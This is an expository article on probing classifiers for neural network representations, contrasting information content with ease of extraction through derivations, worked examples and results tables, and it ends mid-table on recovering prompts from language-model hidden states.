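# What a probe should measure: information content or ease of extraction

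## What a probe is and the two questions behind its score

A neural network processes an input as a series of vectors, lists of hundreds or thousands of numbers that each layer passes to the next. Engineers don't assign meanings to these numbers, and looking at them reveals very little. Probing is a way to find out what information they contain. A researcher picks a known property of the input, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb, and trains a small classifier, called a probe, to predict it from the vector alone. The vector that the network computes for one input at a given layer and position is called a representation.

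Belinkov's *Probing Classifiers* traces probing to 2015, when two groups trained classifiers on word vectors to predict grammatical and semantic properties. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) applied the same idea to image recognition and compared probes to thermometers that measure the temperature at many places in a network at once. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) say probing flourished from 2016 to 2019, and they warn that researchers still have to think carefully about what they can conclude from the presence of information in a network.

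That warning relates to an old disagreement among researchers over whether a probe's score should estimate how much information about the property the representation holds or how easily a limited reader can extract it. Most of the founding evidence dates from 2018 to 2022 and concerns ELMo and BERT, language models that are small by today's standards, but the definitions do not depend on the model.

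### How a probing study runs

Part-of-speech tagging is the usual example. The word "love" can be a noun or a verb. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) points out that only the rest of the sentence shows that it is a noun in "love is blind". A probe can therefore reliably predict the right tag from a representation of "love" only if that representation contains information about the neighbouring words.

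The researcher first freezes the weights of a trained network, because a network that kept learning alongside the probe would adapt to the measurement. She then runs sentences with known tags through it and stores the vector that a chosen layer produces at each word. Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, took their sentences from the Wall Street Journal part of the Penn Treebank, a corpus of about 50,000 sentences with 45 kinds of tag. Each word supplies one training pair, a vector and a tag. The probe trains on most of the sentences, and its score is its accuracy on the rest, which the researcher holds back because a probe can memorize its training examples.

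In Belinkov's notation, the network is $f$, its representation of input $x$ at layer $l$ is $f_l(x)$, and the probe $g$ maps $f_l(x)$ to the property. The score depends on the network, the probe, and the data each was trained on, but researchers usually want to report it as a fact about the network.

The simplest common probe is linear. It multiplies the representation $h$ by a matrix of weights, adds a constant for each tag, and converts the resulting scores into probabilities:

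$$q(t \mid h) = \mathrm{softmax}(Ah + b)_t$$

The softmax function exponentiates the scores and rescales them to sum to 1. A multilayer probe, or multilayer perceptron (MLP), inserts one or more hidden layers. With one hidden layer, and leaving out the constants, it is

$$q(t \mid h) = \mathrm{softmax}(W_2\, g(W_1 h))_t$$

where $g$ now stands for a simple nonlinear function, usually the one that replaces negative numbers with zero (ReLU). The difference in capacity is large. For a representation of 1,000 numbers and 45 tags, a linear probe has 45,045 adjustable parameters, and a probe with 1,000 hidden units has more than a million. With enough hidden units, a single hidden layer can approximate practically any function of the representation. Linear probes have a practical advantage that Alain and Bengio stress: training one is a convex problem, with no inferior local optima to get stuck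 in, so it makes sense to speak of the best linear probe.

The choice between a linear probe and an MLP matters more for some properties than for others. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained both on the first contextual layer of ELMo. For parts of speech, the linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy and the MLP with one hidden layer reached 97.3%. For finding the word on which each word grammatically depends, the MLP reached 92.3%, against 89.0% for a bilinear probe (the counterpart of a linear probe for pairs of words).

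### The score in bits

Accuracy only counts correct answers. To ask how much a representation reveals, researchers turn to information theory, which measures uncertainty in bits. The entropy of a property $T$ is

$$H(T) = -\sum_t p(t) \log_2 p(t)$$

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and 16 equally common tags would have 4 bits. In the English data of Pimentel and colleagues, which use a coarser set of 16 tags, the entropy is 3.61 bits because some tags are much more common than others.

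The conditional entropy $H(T \mid R)$ is the average uncertainty about the tag that remains once the representation $R$ is known. The mutual information is the reduction:

$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R)$$

This is the representation's information content with respect to the property, regardless of what kind of probe extracts it or how long the extraction takes.

Nobody can compute $H(T \mid R)$ directly, since that would require the true probability of every tag given every possible vector. A probe supplies a substitute. Its cross-entropy is its average surprise at the correct answer, $-\log_2 q(t \mid r)$ averaged over the data, and this splits into two parts:

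$$H_q(T \mid R) = H(T \mid R) + \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)$$

The second part, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones. Because it is never negative, a probe's cross-entropy is always at least the true remaining uncertainty, which makes $H(T) - H_q(T \mid R)$ a lower bound on the mutual information. The best probe that Pimentel and colleagues trained on the multilingual version of BERT left 0.23 bits of uncertainty about English tags. The representations therefore hold at least 3.38 of the 3.61 bits, subject to sampling error from a test set of about 25,000 words.

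The split also shows why a poor score is ambiguous. The representation may lack the information, or the probe may have failed to find it, and we can't tell which from the cross-entropy alone.

One response is to include the probe's limits in the definition. For a family of probes V, such as all linear probes, the measure is the entropy of the property minus the lowest cross-entropy that any member of V can reach. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) named this V-information in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. Their definition uses the entropy as estimated by the family, which equals the actual entropy for linear probes with a constant term. V-information equals mutual information if the family contains every function, and is lower or equal for smaller families. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022) applies this inequality to linear probes.

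### Two representations of an exclusive-or

A small example separates the two quantities completely. Two independent tosses of a fair coin give bits $a$ and $b$. The property $Y$ is their exclusive-or, which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they agree. Representation A stores the pair $(a, b)$, and representation B stores only $Y$.

The two values of $Y$ are equally likely, so its entropy is 1 bit. Each representation fully determines $Y$, so each has exactly 1 bit of mutual information with it. In A, that bit is available only from $a$ and $b$ together, because knowing just one of them leaves both values of $Y$ equally likely. Exclusive-or is therefore the canonical example of synergistic information in *Quantifying synergistic mutual information* (2012).

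We now train a linear probe on A. With two possible labels, the softmax reduces to logistic regression, so the probe computes a score $s = w_1 a + w_2 b + c$ and assigns probability $1/(1+e^{-s})$ to $Y = 1$. Its loss in bits on each of the four equally likely cases is as follows.

| $a$ | $b$ | $Y$ | Score $s$ | Cost in bits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | $c$ | $\log_2(1+e^{s})$ |
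| 0 | 1 | 1 | $c + w_2$ | $\log_2(1+e^{-s})$ |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | $c + w_1$ | $\log_2(1+e^{-s})$ |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | $c + w_1 + w_2$ | $\log_2(1+e^{s})$ |

Every cost is the same function, $\varphi(z) = \log_2(1+e^z)$, with $z = s$ in the rows where $Y = 0$ and $z = -s$ in the rows where $Y = 1$. Add up the four values of $z$ and everything cancels:

$$c - (c + w_2) - (c + w_1) + (c + w_1 + w_2) = 0$$

The function $\varphi$ is convex, so its average over the four cases is at least its value at the average $z$, which is $\varphi(0) = \log_2 2 = 1$ bit. No choice of weights brings the average below 1 bit, and setting all the weights to zero, which means answering "fifty-fifty" every time, gives exactly 1 bit. The best linear probe therefore extracts $1 - 1 = 0$ bits from A.

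(Accuracy gives a different impression. A linear probe that answers 1 unless both bits are 0 is right in three cases out of four. But the confident mistake in the fourth case costs at least as much as the other three save. Recalibrating that yes-or-no answer in a second step would recover about 0.31 bits, though a probe with such a step is no longer linear.)

A linear probe easily extracts the full bit from B. With the score $s = k(Y - \tfrac{1}{2})$, its loss is $\log_2(1 + e^{-k/2})$ whether $Y$ is 0 or 1. This loss is below 0.0001 bits at $k = 20$ and approaches zero as $k$ grows.

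A multilayer probe also gets the full bit from A, and it needs only two hidden units. One computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b)$ and the other computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-1)$. The first minus twice the second equals $Y$ in all four cases. The exclusive-or has to be computed either before the probe, as with B, or inside it, as with A. B is not the better representation in general, because it discards the individual bits. A probe for $a$ extracts 1 bit from A and nothing from B.

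Alain and Bengio illustrate the same contrast by printing a photograph of a lion next to a page of hexadecimal code from the photograph's file. The code holds at least as much information as the picture, but a person would need the picture to recognize the lion in time to react.

Real representations are less tidy than A. In an online discussion titled *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, researchers tried to explain why linear probes recover the exclusive-or of many pairs of features from large language models, including pairs with no apparent use. One suggestion was that the network computes each feature slightly differently when the other is present. Even a very small interaction would be enough for a linear probe to recover the exclusive-or. If A had a third number equal to $0.01ab$, a linear probe could recover $Y$ exactly by giving that number a weight of $-200$.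 So a linear probe's success does not rule out that the property is a by-product of the network's other computations.

### What untrained networks revealed

In the toy example anyone can see which component computes the exclusive-or, but in a real study nobody can see whether the representation or the probe does the computation. This problem started the dispute. Hewitt and Liang asked whether a probe that reaches 97% on parts of speech shows that the representation encodes linguistic structure, or whether the probe learned the task by itself. They observed that if a representation keeps all the information about the sentence, a flexible enough probe could learn any task from it, given enough labelled examples.

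Zhang and Bowman had already found evidence that this problem occurs in practice. They compared LSTMs (a type of network that reads a sentence word by word) trained on translation, language modelling and other tasks. Their baseline was an untrained LSTM, with its weights at their random starting values. Their probe had one hidden layer of 1,000 units. They varied how many labelled sentences the probe trained on, and for comparison they scored a rule that gives each word its most frequent tag.

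| Share of the probe's training data | Most frequent tag for each word | Untrained LSTM, first layer | Best trained LSTM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 89.9% | 93.7–93.8% | 97.0% |
| 10% | 88.6% | 90.5–90.6% | 96.1% |
| 1% | 81.8% | 74.5% | 94.8% |

With all the data, an untrained network came within about three points of the best trained one. It also beat the most-frequent-tag rule by almost four points, so the probe must have been extracting some information about the context from random vectors. With 1% of the data, the untrained network fell twenty points behind the best trained one and scored below the rule.

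Zhang and Bowman explained this as memorization by the probe. An untrained LSTM still mixes neighbouring words into each vector, and a probe with plenty of examples can learn which configurations of words go with which tags. They checked this by training probes to identify a nearby word from about 1,000 options, and probes on the untrained networks beat those on every trained one. The untrained networks' vectors preserved the words themselves better, even though the trained networks' vectors were better for predicting tags. This result fits their explanation well, but it doesn't directly show that the tagging probes relied on neighbouring words.

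Hewitt and Liang found the same pattern with ELMo. They ran an untrained LSTM over ELMo's own word vectors, and a linear probe on it scored 96.3% on parts of speech, compared with 97.2% and 96.6% for ELMo's two contextual layers. With a multilayer probe, the untrained network scored 97.1%, slightly above the 97.0% for ELMo's second layer. This baseline is stronger than a fully random network because its word vectors were trained and only the LSTM was random. Part-of-speech tagging also leaves little room for improvement over a baseline, because most English words nearly always take the same tag. The gap was wider on grammatical dependencies, where the bilinear probe scored 79.9% on the untrained network and 89.7% on ELMo's first layer.

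Random layers can even help a linear probe. Alain and Bengio placed linear probes along an untrained network for recognizing handwritten digits, and the error fell from 8% to 2% across its layers. No layer can add information about the digit that the image did not contain, so the improvement must come from how the random layers represent that information. This is the same effect as in the exclusive-or example, except that nobody designed it here.

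Whether these results count against probing depends on what the score is for. If it should estimate information content, the untrained networks deserve their high scores, because their vectors do contain the words and their context, and a probe that learns the task by itself is a good instrument. If it should estimate ease of extraction, meaning how little capacity, data or description length a probe needs to predict the property, then accuracy with unlimited examples is too coarse a measure, and the 1% row in the table is closer to the right one. Control tasks, which give words random labels that a probe can only memorize, are a later attempt to correct for the same problem. Neither quantity shows whether the network itself uses the property. Belinkov points out that the network finishes its training before the probe begins, so a probe may well find information that plays no part in the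 network's own predictions. To find out, a researcher has to change the representation and check whether the network's behaviour changes.

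## The case for measuring how much information is present

In 2020, Pimentel and colleagues argued that a probe's score should estimate information content. On this view, researchers who ask how much a representation encodes about parts of speech are asking for the mutual information between the representation and the tag, a quantity that information theory already defines. The probe is only an instrument for estimating it. Using a weaker probe doesn't reduce what the representation encodes, just as using a worse thermometer doesn't make a room colder.

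The definition gives one number for each representation and property, no matter who measures it. *Do We Really Need GNNs with Explicit Structural Modeling?* (2025), a study of language-model representations, still describes training a probe as estimating mutual information.

### Why the best-scoring probe gives the best estimate

The argument starts from the split of a probe's cross-entropy into the true conditional entropy and the probe's error. To derive it, write the conditional entropy as $-\mathbb{E}[\log_2 p(t \mid r)]$, where $p$ is the true probability of a tag given a representation and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the language. Multiplying and dividing by the probe's own probability $q$ inside the logarithm changes nothing, but it separates the two parts:

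$$H(T \mid R) = -\mathbb{E}[\log_2 q(t \mid r)] - \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{p(t \mid r)}{q(t \mid r)}\right] = H_q(T \mid R) - \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)$$

The error can't be negative, because the logarithm is concave. The average of a logarithm is therefore at most the logarithm of the average:

$$-\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{q(t \mid r)}{p(t \mid r)}\right] \le \log_2 \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{q(t \mid r)}{p(t \mid r)}\right] \le \log_2 1 = 0$$

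The last step holds because averaging $q/p$ over the true probabilities adds up the probe's probabilities, which sum to at most 1. So $H(T) - H_q(T \mid R)$ is a lower bound on $I(T;R)$, and it falls short by exactly the KL term. Since $I(T;R)$ and $H(T)$ don't depend on the probe, a probe with lower cross-entropy has a smaller KL term and gives a tighter bound. The derivation holds for any number of layers and parameters. For the pair of bits in the exclusive-or example, a linear probe gives only the trivial bound of at least 0 bits, while a multilayer probe gives a bound of at least 1 bit.

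This contradicts the common advice to prefer simple probes. But a larger probe isn't always better, because the cross-entropy must be measured on data the probe did not train on. A probe that memorizes its training words can reach a cross-entropy on those words below the true conditional entropy, so the bound no longer holds there. Memorizing also raises its cross-entropy on new words, where a smaller probe may do better.

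### "Encoded" or "learned"

Hewitt and Liang ask whether the representation encodes the structure or the probe has learned the task. Pimentel and colleagues call this a false dichotomy, because a good score requires both. Every probe has to learn from labelled examples which vectors go with which tags, even when the representation is perfect, and no probe can predict the tags better than the information in the vectors allows.

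For English, the best probe on BERT left 0.23 bits of uncertainty about the tag. That figure is the sum of the true remaining uncertainty and the probe's error, so each is at most 0.23 bits. The representation therefore holds nearly all the information about the tag, and the probe has learned to extract nearly all of it.

In a footnote, Pimentel and colleagues concede that their objection assumes an exclusive "or". Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defend the inclusive reading. They use the same equation to argue that the cross-entropy falls if the representation holds more information, and also if the probe fits the true probabilities better. Pimentel and colleagues are right about a single very good score, which leaves little doubt about either term. But researchers mostly compare scores. If one representation leaves 0.36 bits of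 uncertainty and another leaves 0.29, the difference may lie in the information or in the probes' errors, as Zhu and Rudzicz argue.

### Properties that a linear probe would miss

An older argument for powerful probes is that a network may store a property in a form that no weighted sum of its activations can recover. In *What you can cram into a single \$&!#\* vector*, Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018) designed ten probing tasks with 100,000 training sentences each, so that they could train multilayer probes in case the networks encoded a property non-linearly.

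Most of the properties did not need a multilayer probe. For an LSTM trained on English-to-French translation, the multilayer probe beat logistic regression by less than three points on six tasks, including the tense of the main verb and the number of its subject. The gap was larger on three others. Accuracy was 51.7% rather than 45.7% for the depth of the sentence's parse tree, 73.2% rather than 69.9% for detecting a replaced word, and 75.4% rather than 71.8% for detecting two swapped clauses. Conneau and colleagues note that these three tasks arguably require the most nuanced linguistic knowledge. If so, a researcher who uses only linear probes will underestimate how much information is present about the most interesting properties.

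A result from Conneau and colleagues suggests that even a multilayer probe can miss a lot. They trained one network to reproduce its input sentence, a task that rewards keeping the words. Yet a probe trained to identify which of 1,000 words the sentence contained was right only 17.5% of the time on this network, compared with 88.8% on an untrained network of the same design. They suspect that the trained network stores the words in a complex way that their probes can't easily read. Both figures come from logistic regression, which consistently beat the multilayer probe on this task. Pimentel and colleagues' rule is to take the best score, which sometimes comes from the simpler probe when data is limited.

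*Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025), a study of word forms in modern language models, trains both a linear and a multilayer probe at every layer and compares them to infer whether the encoding is linear. Someone who cared only about information content would need just the better of the two scores, because comparing them only helps show what form the information takes.

### Control functions and the gain

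A probe given only the word, without the rest of the sentence, would also do well, so BERT's 3.38 bits out of 3.61 are less impressive than they sound. Hewitt and Liang had dealt with this by changing the labels, whereas Pimentel and colleagues keep the labels and change the representation.

They apply what they call a control function, $\mathbf{c}$, which strips the context out of a representation in two steps. The first step maps the vector back to the word it came from. This is possible in principle if BERT never produces the same vector for two different words or contexts, which they assume. The second step looks up a fixed vector for that word, the same in every sentence. By the data-processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory, no function of a representation can hold more information about the tag than the representation does. The difference is the gain:

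$$\mathcal{G} = I(T;R) - I(T;\mathbf{c}(R))$$

The same theorem implies that the gain can't be negative. Each of its two terms is the entropy of the tags minus a conditional entropy, so the entropy of the tags cancels. That leaves the uncertainty about the tag given the word's fixed vector, minus the uncertainty given the representation. This difference equals the conditional mutual information $I(T;R \mid \mathbf{c}(R))$, the information about the tag that the representation adds to the word's fixed vector.

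To estimate the gain, the researcher trains one probe on the representations and another on the fixed vectors, and subtracts the first cross-entropy from the second. Each cross-entropy includes its own probe's error, so

$$\text{estimated gain} = \mathcal{G} + \mathrm{KL}_{\mathbf{c}(R)} - \mathrm{KL}_{R}$$

Each cross-entropy is an upper bound on the entropy it estimates, but the difference between two cross-entropies is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the difference between the entropies. It is a good estimate only if the two errors are small or nearly equal, and nobody can measure either error. Zhu and Rudzicz show that Hewitt and Liang's selectivity, the difference between a probe's accuracy on the real labels and its accuracy on random ones, has an error of the same form when measured in bits.

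They also report that the two criteria agree closely in practice, but their evidence is weak. Across more than 10,000 probe settings, the rank correlation between selectivity and gain was 0.16 in English, 0.09 in French and 0.14 in Spanish. They call these correlations high because they match the correlations between the accuracy and cross-entropy versions of each criterion, but those are themselves only 0.06 to 0.18.

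### The experiment on eleven languages

Pimentel and colleagues estimated the gain for multilingual BERT in eleven languages. Their main control was fastText, a method that gives each word one fixed vector, built partly from the word's letter sequences. Their probes were multilayer networks with each hidden layer half as wide as the one before. For every estimate, they trained 50 probes with randomly chosen depth, width and dropout (a technique for reducing overfitting), picked the one with the lowest cross-entropy on validation data, and reported its cross-entropy on a separate test set.

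They did this for parts of speech and for dependency labels, which name the relation between a word and the word it grammatically depends on. Dependency labels should depend much more on context than parts of speech do, since "love" is the subject in "love is blind" but the object in "greed can blind love". For dependency labels, the probe received the vectors of both words.

All quantities in the table are in bits, except the number of words in the part-of-speech training data.

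| Language | Training words | Entropy of tags | Left with BERT | Left with fastText | Gain, parts of speech | Gain, dependency labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Basque | 72,869 | 3.17 | 0.36 | 0.29 | −0.06 | 0.13 |
| Czech | 1,173,281 | 3.33 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| English | 203,762 | 3.61 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0.55 |
| Finnish | 162,584 | 3.17 | 0.25 | 0.19 | −0.06 | 0.10 |
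| Indonesian | 97,495 | 3.24 | 0.38 | 0.35 | −0.03 | 0.36 |
| Korean | 295,899 | 3.04 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| Marathi | 2,997 | 3.17 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| Tamil | 6,329 | 3.15 | 0.58 | 0.47 | −0.11 | 0.06 |
| Telugu | 5,082 | 2.73 | 0.42 | 0.42 | −0.00 | 0.23 |
| Turkish | 37,769 | 3.03 | 0.36 | 0.23 | −0.13 | 0.05 |
| Urdu | 108,674 | 3.23 | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.30 |

(Some gains differ from the subtraction by 0.01 because of rounding.)

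For parts of speech, BERT beat fastText in only five of the eleven languages, and its largest gain was 0.27 bits, in Korean. The possible gain was small. In English, for example, fastText left 0.39 bits of uncertainty, so no representation could have added more than that. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that part-of-speech tagging is a poor test of what a contextual representation contains.

BERT's gain for dependency labels was positive in every language but again modest. The largest gain was 0.55 bits in English, or 12.2% of the labels' entropy, and in five languages it was below 5%.

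### What the negative gains mean

A true gain can't be negative, but six of the part-of-speech estimates are. In Basque, BERT's vectors appear to hold 0.06 bits less information about the tag than fastText vectors, even though one could in principle compute the fastText vectors from BERT's. Pimentel and colleagues attribute this to finite training data. To match fastText, a probe on BERT would first have to identify the word from its vector, and it doesn't fully learn to do so from limited examples.

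A negative gain also gives a minimum size for the probe's error. Turkish has the lowest estimated gain. BERT's vectors determine the fastText vectors, so the true uncertainty that remains with BERT is at most the true uncertainty with fastText, which is at most 0.23 bits. The best of the 50 probes on BERT had a cross-entropy of 0.36 bits, so at least 0.13 bits of that come from the probe, ignoring sampling error. The tightest known bound on what BERT's vectors contain about Turkish tags therefore comes from a probe trained on fastText.

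The experiment's second control gave every word a one-hot vector, a list of zeros with a single 1 in the position reserved for that word. Such a vector identifies the word exactly, so in principle it holds at least as much information as the word's fastText vector. Yet one-hot vectors left more uncertainty than fastText in all eleven languages, with 0.64 bits against 0.39 in English and 0.88 against 0.23 in Turkish. This happens because a probe on one-hot vectors can only guess for words missing from its training data, whereas fastText gives similar vectors to similar words. The two controls therefore differ in ease of extraction, or how readily a probe can learn from them. The measurement was designed to capture only content but also picked up ease of extraction, and the same procedure produced the positive gains.

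Pimentel and colleagues themselves wrote that the negative gains show the need for a formal definition of ease of extraction, which they left to others. In *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021), Pimentel and Cotterell described the 2020 analysis as covering only the limit of unlimited data, where there is no point in using a pretrained network. They argued that with finite data, processing can make information more available and extra input can do harm.

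Their example of harm uses two independent fair coins. A learner has to predict the second coin from the first and initially believes that the coins match two times in three. It gives the right answer a probability of 2/3 half the time and 1/3 the other half, so its average log loss is 1.08 bits. If it ignored the first coin, its loss would be 1 bit. The first coin carries no information about the second, but its value to this learner is −0.08 bits.

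One way to avoid penalizing BERT when the word is hard to recover from its representation is to give the probe the word as well. In *Conditional probing* (2021), one probe receives the baseline vector together with the representation, and the other receives the baseline together with a block of zeros. The first probe can get the word from the baseline, so it needs the representation only for information the baseline lacks, though it can still overfit.

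### Floors and ceilings for newer models

*How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, applies a measure related to the gain to larger language models. The measure is the fraction of the distance between a floor and a ceiling that a probe's score covers. The floor is what simple features of the input already predict, and the ceiling is what the full input can predict. The ceiling relies on the data-processing inequality, since no representation can contain more information about a property than the input does.

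Comparing the probe's score with the highest achievable score changed the interpretation of the results in a controlled task where that ceiling was known. When Garg shifted the data, the probe's $R^2$ (the share of the property's variance that it predicts) fell from 0.64 to 0.40, which made the representation look worse. But the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, and the share of the ceiling that the probe reached rose slightly, from 78% to 82%.

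He then computed floors for four well-known studies. Probes on Llama-2, a language model from Meta, predict where in the world a named place lies. A predictor using only the letter sequences in the names reaches an $R^2$ of 0.61, but the probes cover most of the distance from that floor to the ceiling. Probes for a user's age, gender, education and social status do not clearly beat the text. Their published accuracies are 94% to 98%, and a classifier given only the words of the conversation reaches 92% to 98%. Garg points out that the role-played conversations in that study were written to reveal these attributes, so the scores can't show whether the model represents them. He could not estimate the ceiling for published models and set it to a perfect score, so the shares are approximate.

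One of his cases resembles the negative gains. A linear probe on a network trained on move sequences from the board game Othello recovers whether each square is black, white or empty with 74% accuracy. This is worse than the 80% reached by a classifier that uses who placed each disc but doesn't account for flips. Yet a linear probe on the same kind of network reaches 99% when the labels are "mine", "theirs" and "empty". Anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert one set of labels into the other, so the low score reflects the probe's limits and not missing information.

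### How much information a sample can certify

Even a perfect probe would face statistical limits, and for part-of-speech tags the main one is sampling error. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, give a margin of error for measured cross-entropy that is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size. If a probe never assigns the correct tag a probability below one in a thousand, the margin at 95% confidence is about 0.09 bits for the English test set of 24,958 words. For the 412-word Marathi test set, it is about 0.67 bits, nearly five times the estimated gain. These are worst-case margins, and typical errors are smaller. However, the formula assumes independent samples, and words from the same sentence are not independent.

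McAllester and Stratos's main theorem applies to any method that takes $N$ samples and returns a lower bound on the mutual information that is correct with 99% probability, whatever the true distribution. They prove that such a method will almost never return more than $2\ln N + 5$ nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). The proof works like the birthday paradox. If a property has well over $N^2$ equally likely values, $N$ samples will probably contain no repeats, and they would look the same if the property had infinitely many values. To be correct that reliably, the method has to allow for the smaller number of values, whose entropy is only a little over $2\ln N$, and mutual information can't exceed entropy. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) points out that the sample therefore has to grow exponentially with the information one wants to certify.

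This limit is harmless for the English tags. With 24,958 samples it is about 36 bits, ten times the entropy of the tags, and counting how often each of the 16 categories occurs is enough to estimate that entropy. The limit becomes severe for properties with a huge number of possible values, such as a whole parse tree or the sentence itself. McAllester and Stratos trained on 68,348 pairs of related news articles and estimated that the two articles in a pair share about 120 bits. By their own theorem, certifying that figure would take around $10^{17}$ pairs.

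They recommend giving up the guarantee and estimating the information as a difference between two cross-entropies. On artificial data with 106.3 nats of mutual information, this method gave an estimate of 104.2, while one widely used lower bound plateaued at 4.85. But like the gain, the estimate can be too high or too low, because each cross-entropy has an unknown error, so their difference has an error of unknown sign.

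## Whether the amount of information differs between representations

In the 2020 paper where they argued for measuring information content, Pimentel and colleagues also proved that, under one assumption, all representations of a sentence contain the same amount of information. BERT's vectors for a sentence, for example, contain exactly as much information about any property of the sentence as the sentence itself does. Errors in estimating information content therefore matter more than they would if representations differed widely in it.

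### The proof

They assume, as they already did for their control functions, that the network never computes the same vector for two different inputs. Mathematicians call such a map injective. It can be undone, since a large enough table could list every vector next to the sentence it came from.

Let $S$ be the sentence, $T$ the property and $f$ the network. Pimentel and colleagues apply the data-processing inequality (processing can't add information) twice, once to the network and once to its inverse:

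$$\begin{aligned} I(T;S) &\ge I(T;f(S)) \\ &\ge I(T;f^{-1}(f(S))) \\ &= I(T;S) \end{aligned}$$

The chain begins and ends with the same quantity, so both inequalities must be equalities. The proof doesn't require the network to be trained or the property to be linguistic.

It has an awkward consequence for comparing representations. Suppose that $R_1$ and $R_2$ come from two injective layers, and that a researcher trains a probe on each. The true conditional entropies in the two scores are now equal, so they cancel:

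$$H_{q_1}(T \mid R_1) - H_{q_2}(T \mid R_2) = \mathrm{KL}_1 - \mathrm{KL}_2$$

The two scores differ only because the probes' errors differ, and a researcher who wants to measure information content tries to eliminate those errors.

The gain has the same problem. With perfect probes, it becomes $I(T;S) - I(T;W) = I(T;S \mid W)$, where $W$ is the word. This is the information the sentence adds about the tag once the word is known. The network no longer appears in the formula. The estimated gain of 0.16 bits for English tags would then be a fact about English, and any other injective network would have the same true gain. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that we learn about language from a perfect probe, not about representations. They call the search for syntax in BERT's vectors "nonsensical" under their definition.

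Measuring information content also can't show what a network has learned about the world. For example, probes on Llama-2 can predict where a named place lies. But an unrestricted probe could map the name "Nairobi" to the city's coordinates by itself, so a network that had never learned any geography would contain just as much information about those coordinates, as long as it represented each name differently.

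The argument depends on the assumption that no two sentences share a vector, which Pimentel and colleagues consider mild. There are only countably many sentences but uncountably many vectors, and vectors drawn at random from a normal distribution would never coincide. However, a network doesn't draw its vectors at random, and one that multiplied everything by zero would map every sentence to the same vector. Pimentel and colleagues also set aside the fact that computers store numbers with limited precision.

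### A theorem about left-to-right models

Five years later, *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proved a version of the assumption for decoder-only transformers, the design behind most current language models. These models split a prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and compute a vector for each one at every layer. A token's vector depends only on that token and earlier ones. The model predicts the next token from the final layer's vector at the last position.

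The theorem requires a finite vocabulary, a maximum prompt length, at least one attention head (the component that copies information between positions) in each layer, and initial weights drawn from a distribution with a density, such as a normal distribution. Every component must be real-analytic, meaning that a power series describes it around each point. Most modern components qualify, but ReLU doesn't because of its kink at zero. Training must consist of a finite number of gradient descent steps, on the full data or in batches, with step sizes between 0 and 1. Under these conditions, no two different prompts have the same final vector at the last position, with probability one.

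The proof takes two prompts and treats the squared distance between their vectors as a function of the weights. This function is real-analytic, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, like a curve on a sheet of paper. It isn't zero everywhere, because there are always weights that give the two prompts different vectors, for instance weights that make the last position attend almost entirely to the first token where the prompts differ. Random initial weights therefore have zero probability of giving both prompts the same vector, and since there are finitely many pairs of prompts, this holds for all of them at once. Training doesn't change this, because a gradient step can't map a region with volume onto a set without any.

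All the vectors of a layer together must also identify the prompt, because the model computes the last vector from them. An earlier position's vector is the last vector of a shorter prompt, so it identifies the text up to that point. For the last position at other layers, *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) proves that either some pair of prompts gets the same vector whatever the weights are, or almost all choices of weights give every prompt a different vector. The theorem doesn't cover BERT, because BERT reads in both directions. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026) calls the injectivity of such models an open question.

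These proofs assume real numbers with infinitely many digits. Von Strauss points out that actual weights lie on a finite grid, where the argument about training doesn't strictly hold. He adds that his version leaves out common practices such as gradient clipping. Whether the models people use are injective is therefore partly an empirical question.

Nikolaou and colleagues took 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web text and computer code, and compared the last vectors of all 5 billion pairs. They counted a pair as a collision if the distance between its vectors was below 0.000001, and report none in any layer of the six language models they tested. The smallest distance in the final layer of Llama-3.1-8B was 0.62. They then appended every token in the vocabulary to each of the ten prompts with the closest vectors. This produced more than 343 billion pairs for Gemma 3 1B, and they again found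 no collisions.

This is good evidence for ordinary text. But two random web pages differ almost everywhere, so most of the 5 billion pairs were easy to tell apart. The pairs in the second test differ only in their last token, which feeds directly into the vector being compared. A harder test would use long prompts with a small difference in the middle.

### Recovering the text

Nikolaou and colleagues also built an algorithm, SipIt, that recovers a prompt from its vectors. It needs the model's weights and the vectors at every position of one layer. Starting at the first position, it computes the vector that each candidate token would produce and keeps the token whose vector matches. It then moves to the next position, with the recovered text as context. In the worst case it has to try the whole vocabulary at every position, but it uses gradients to try likely candidates first. On 100 prompts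 of 20 tokens each, it recovered every token from the vectors of GPT-2 small, an early and very small language model, in 28 seconds per prompt on average. Trying candidates in random order took more than an hour.

Słowikowski and Majewski attacked the same model with a different search. Their method adjusts an artificial token vector until the model's output is close to the target, then looks for real tokens near that vector. The table gives their results on ten-token prompts from web text, along with the result they measured for SipIt on 100 such prompts.

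| Search | Prompts recovered exactly | Seconds per token |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Up to 600 steps, 100 candidates | 35.0% | 9.7 |
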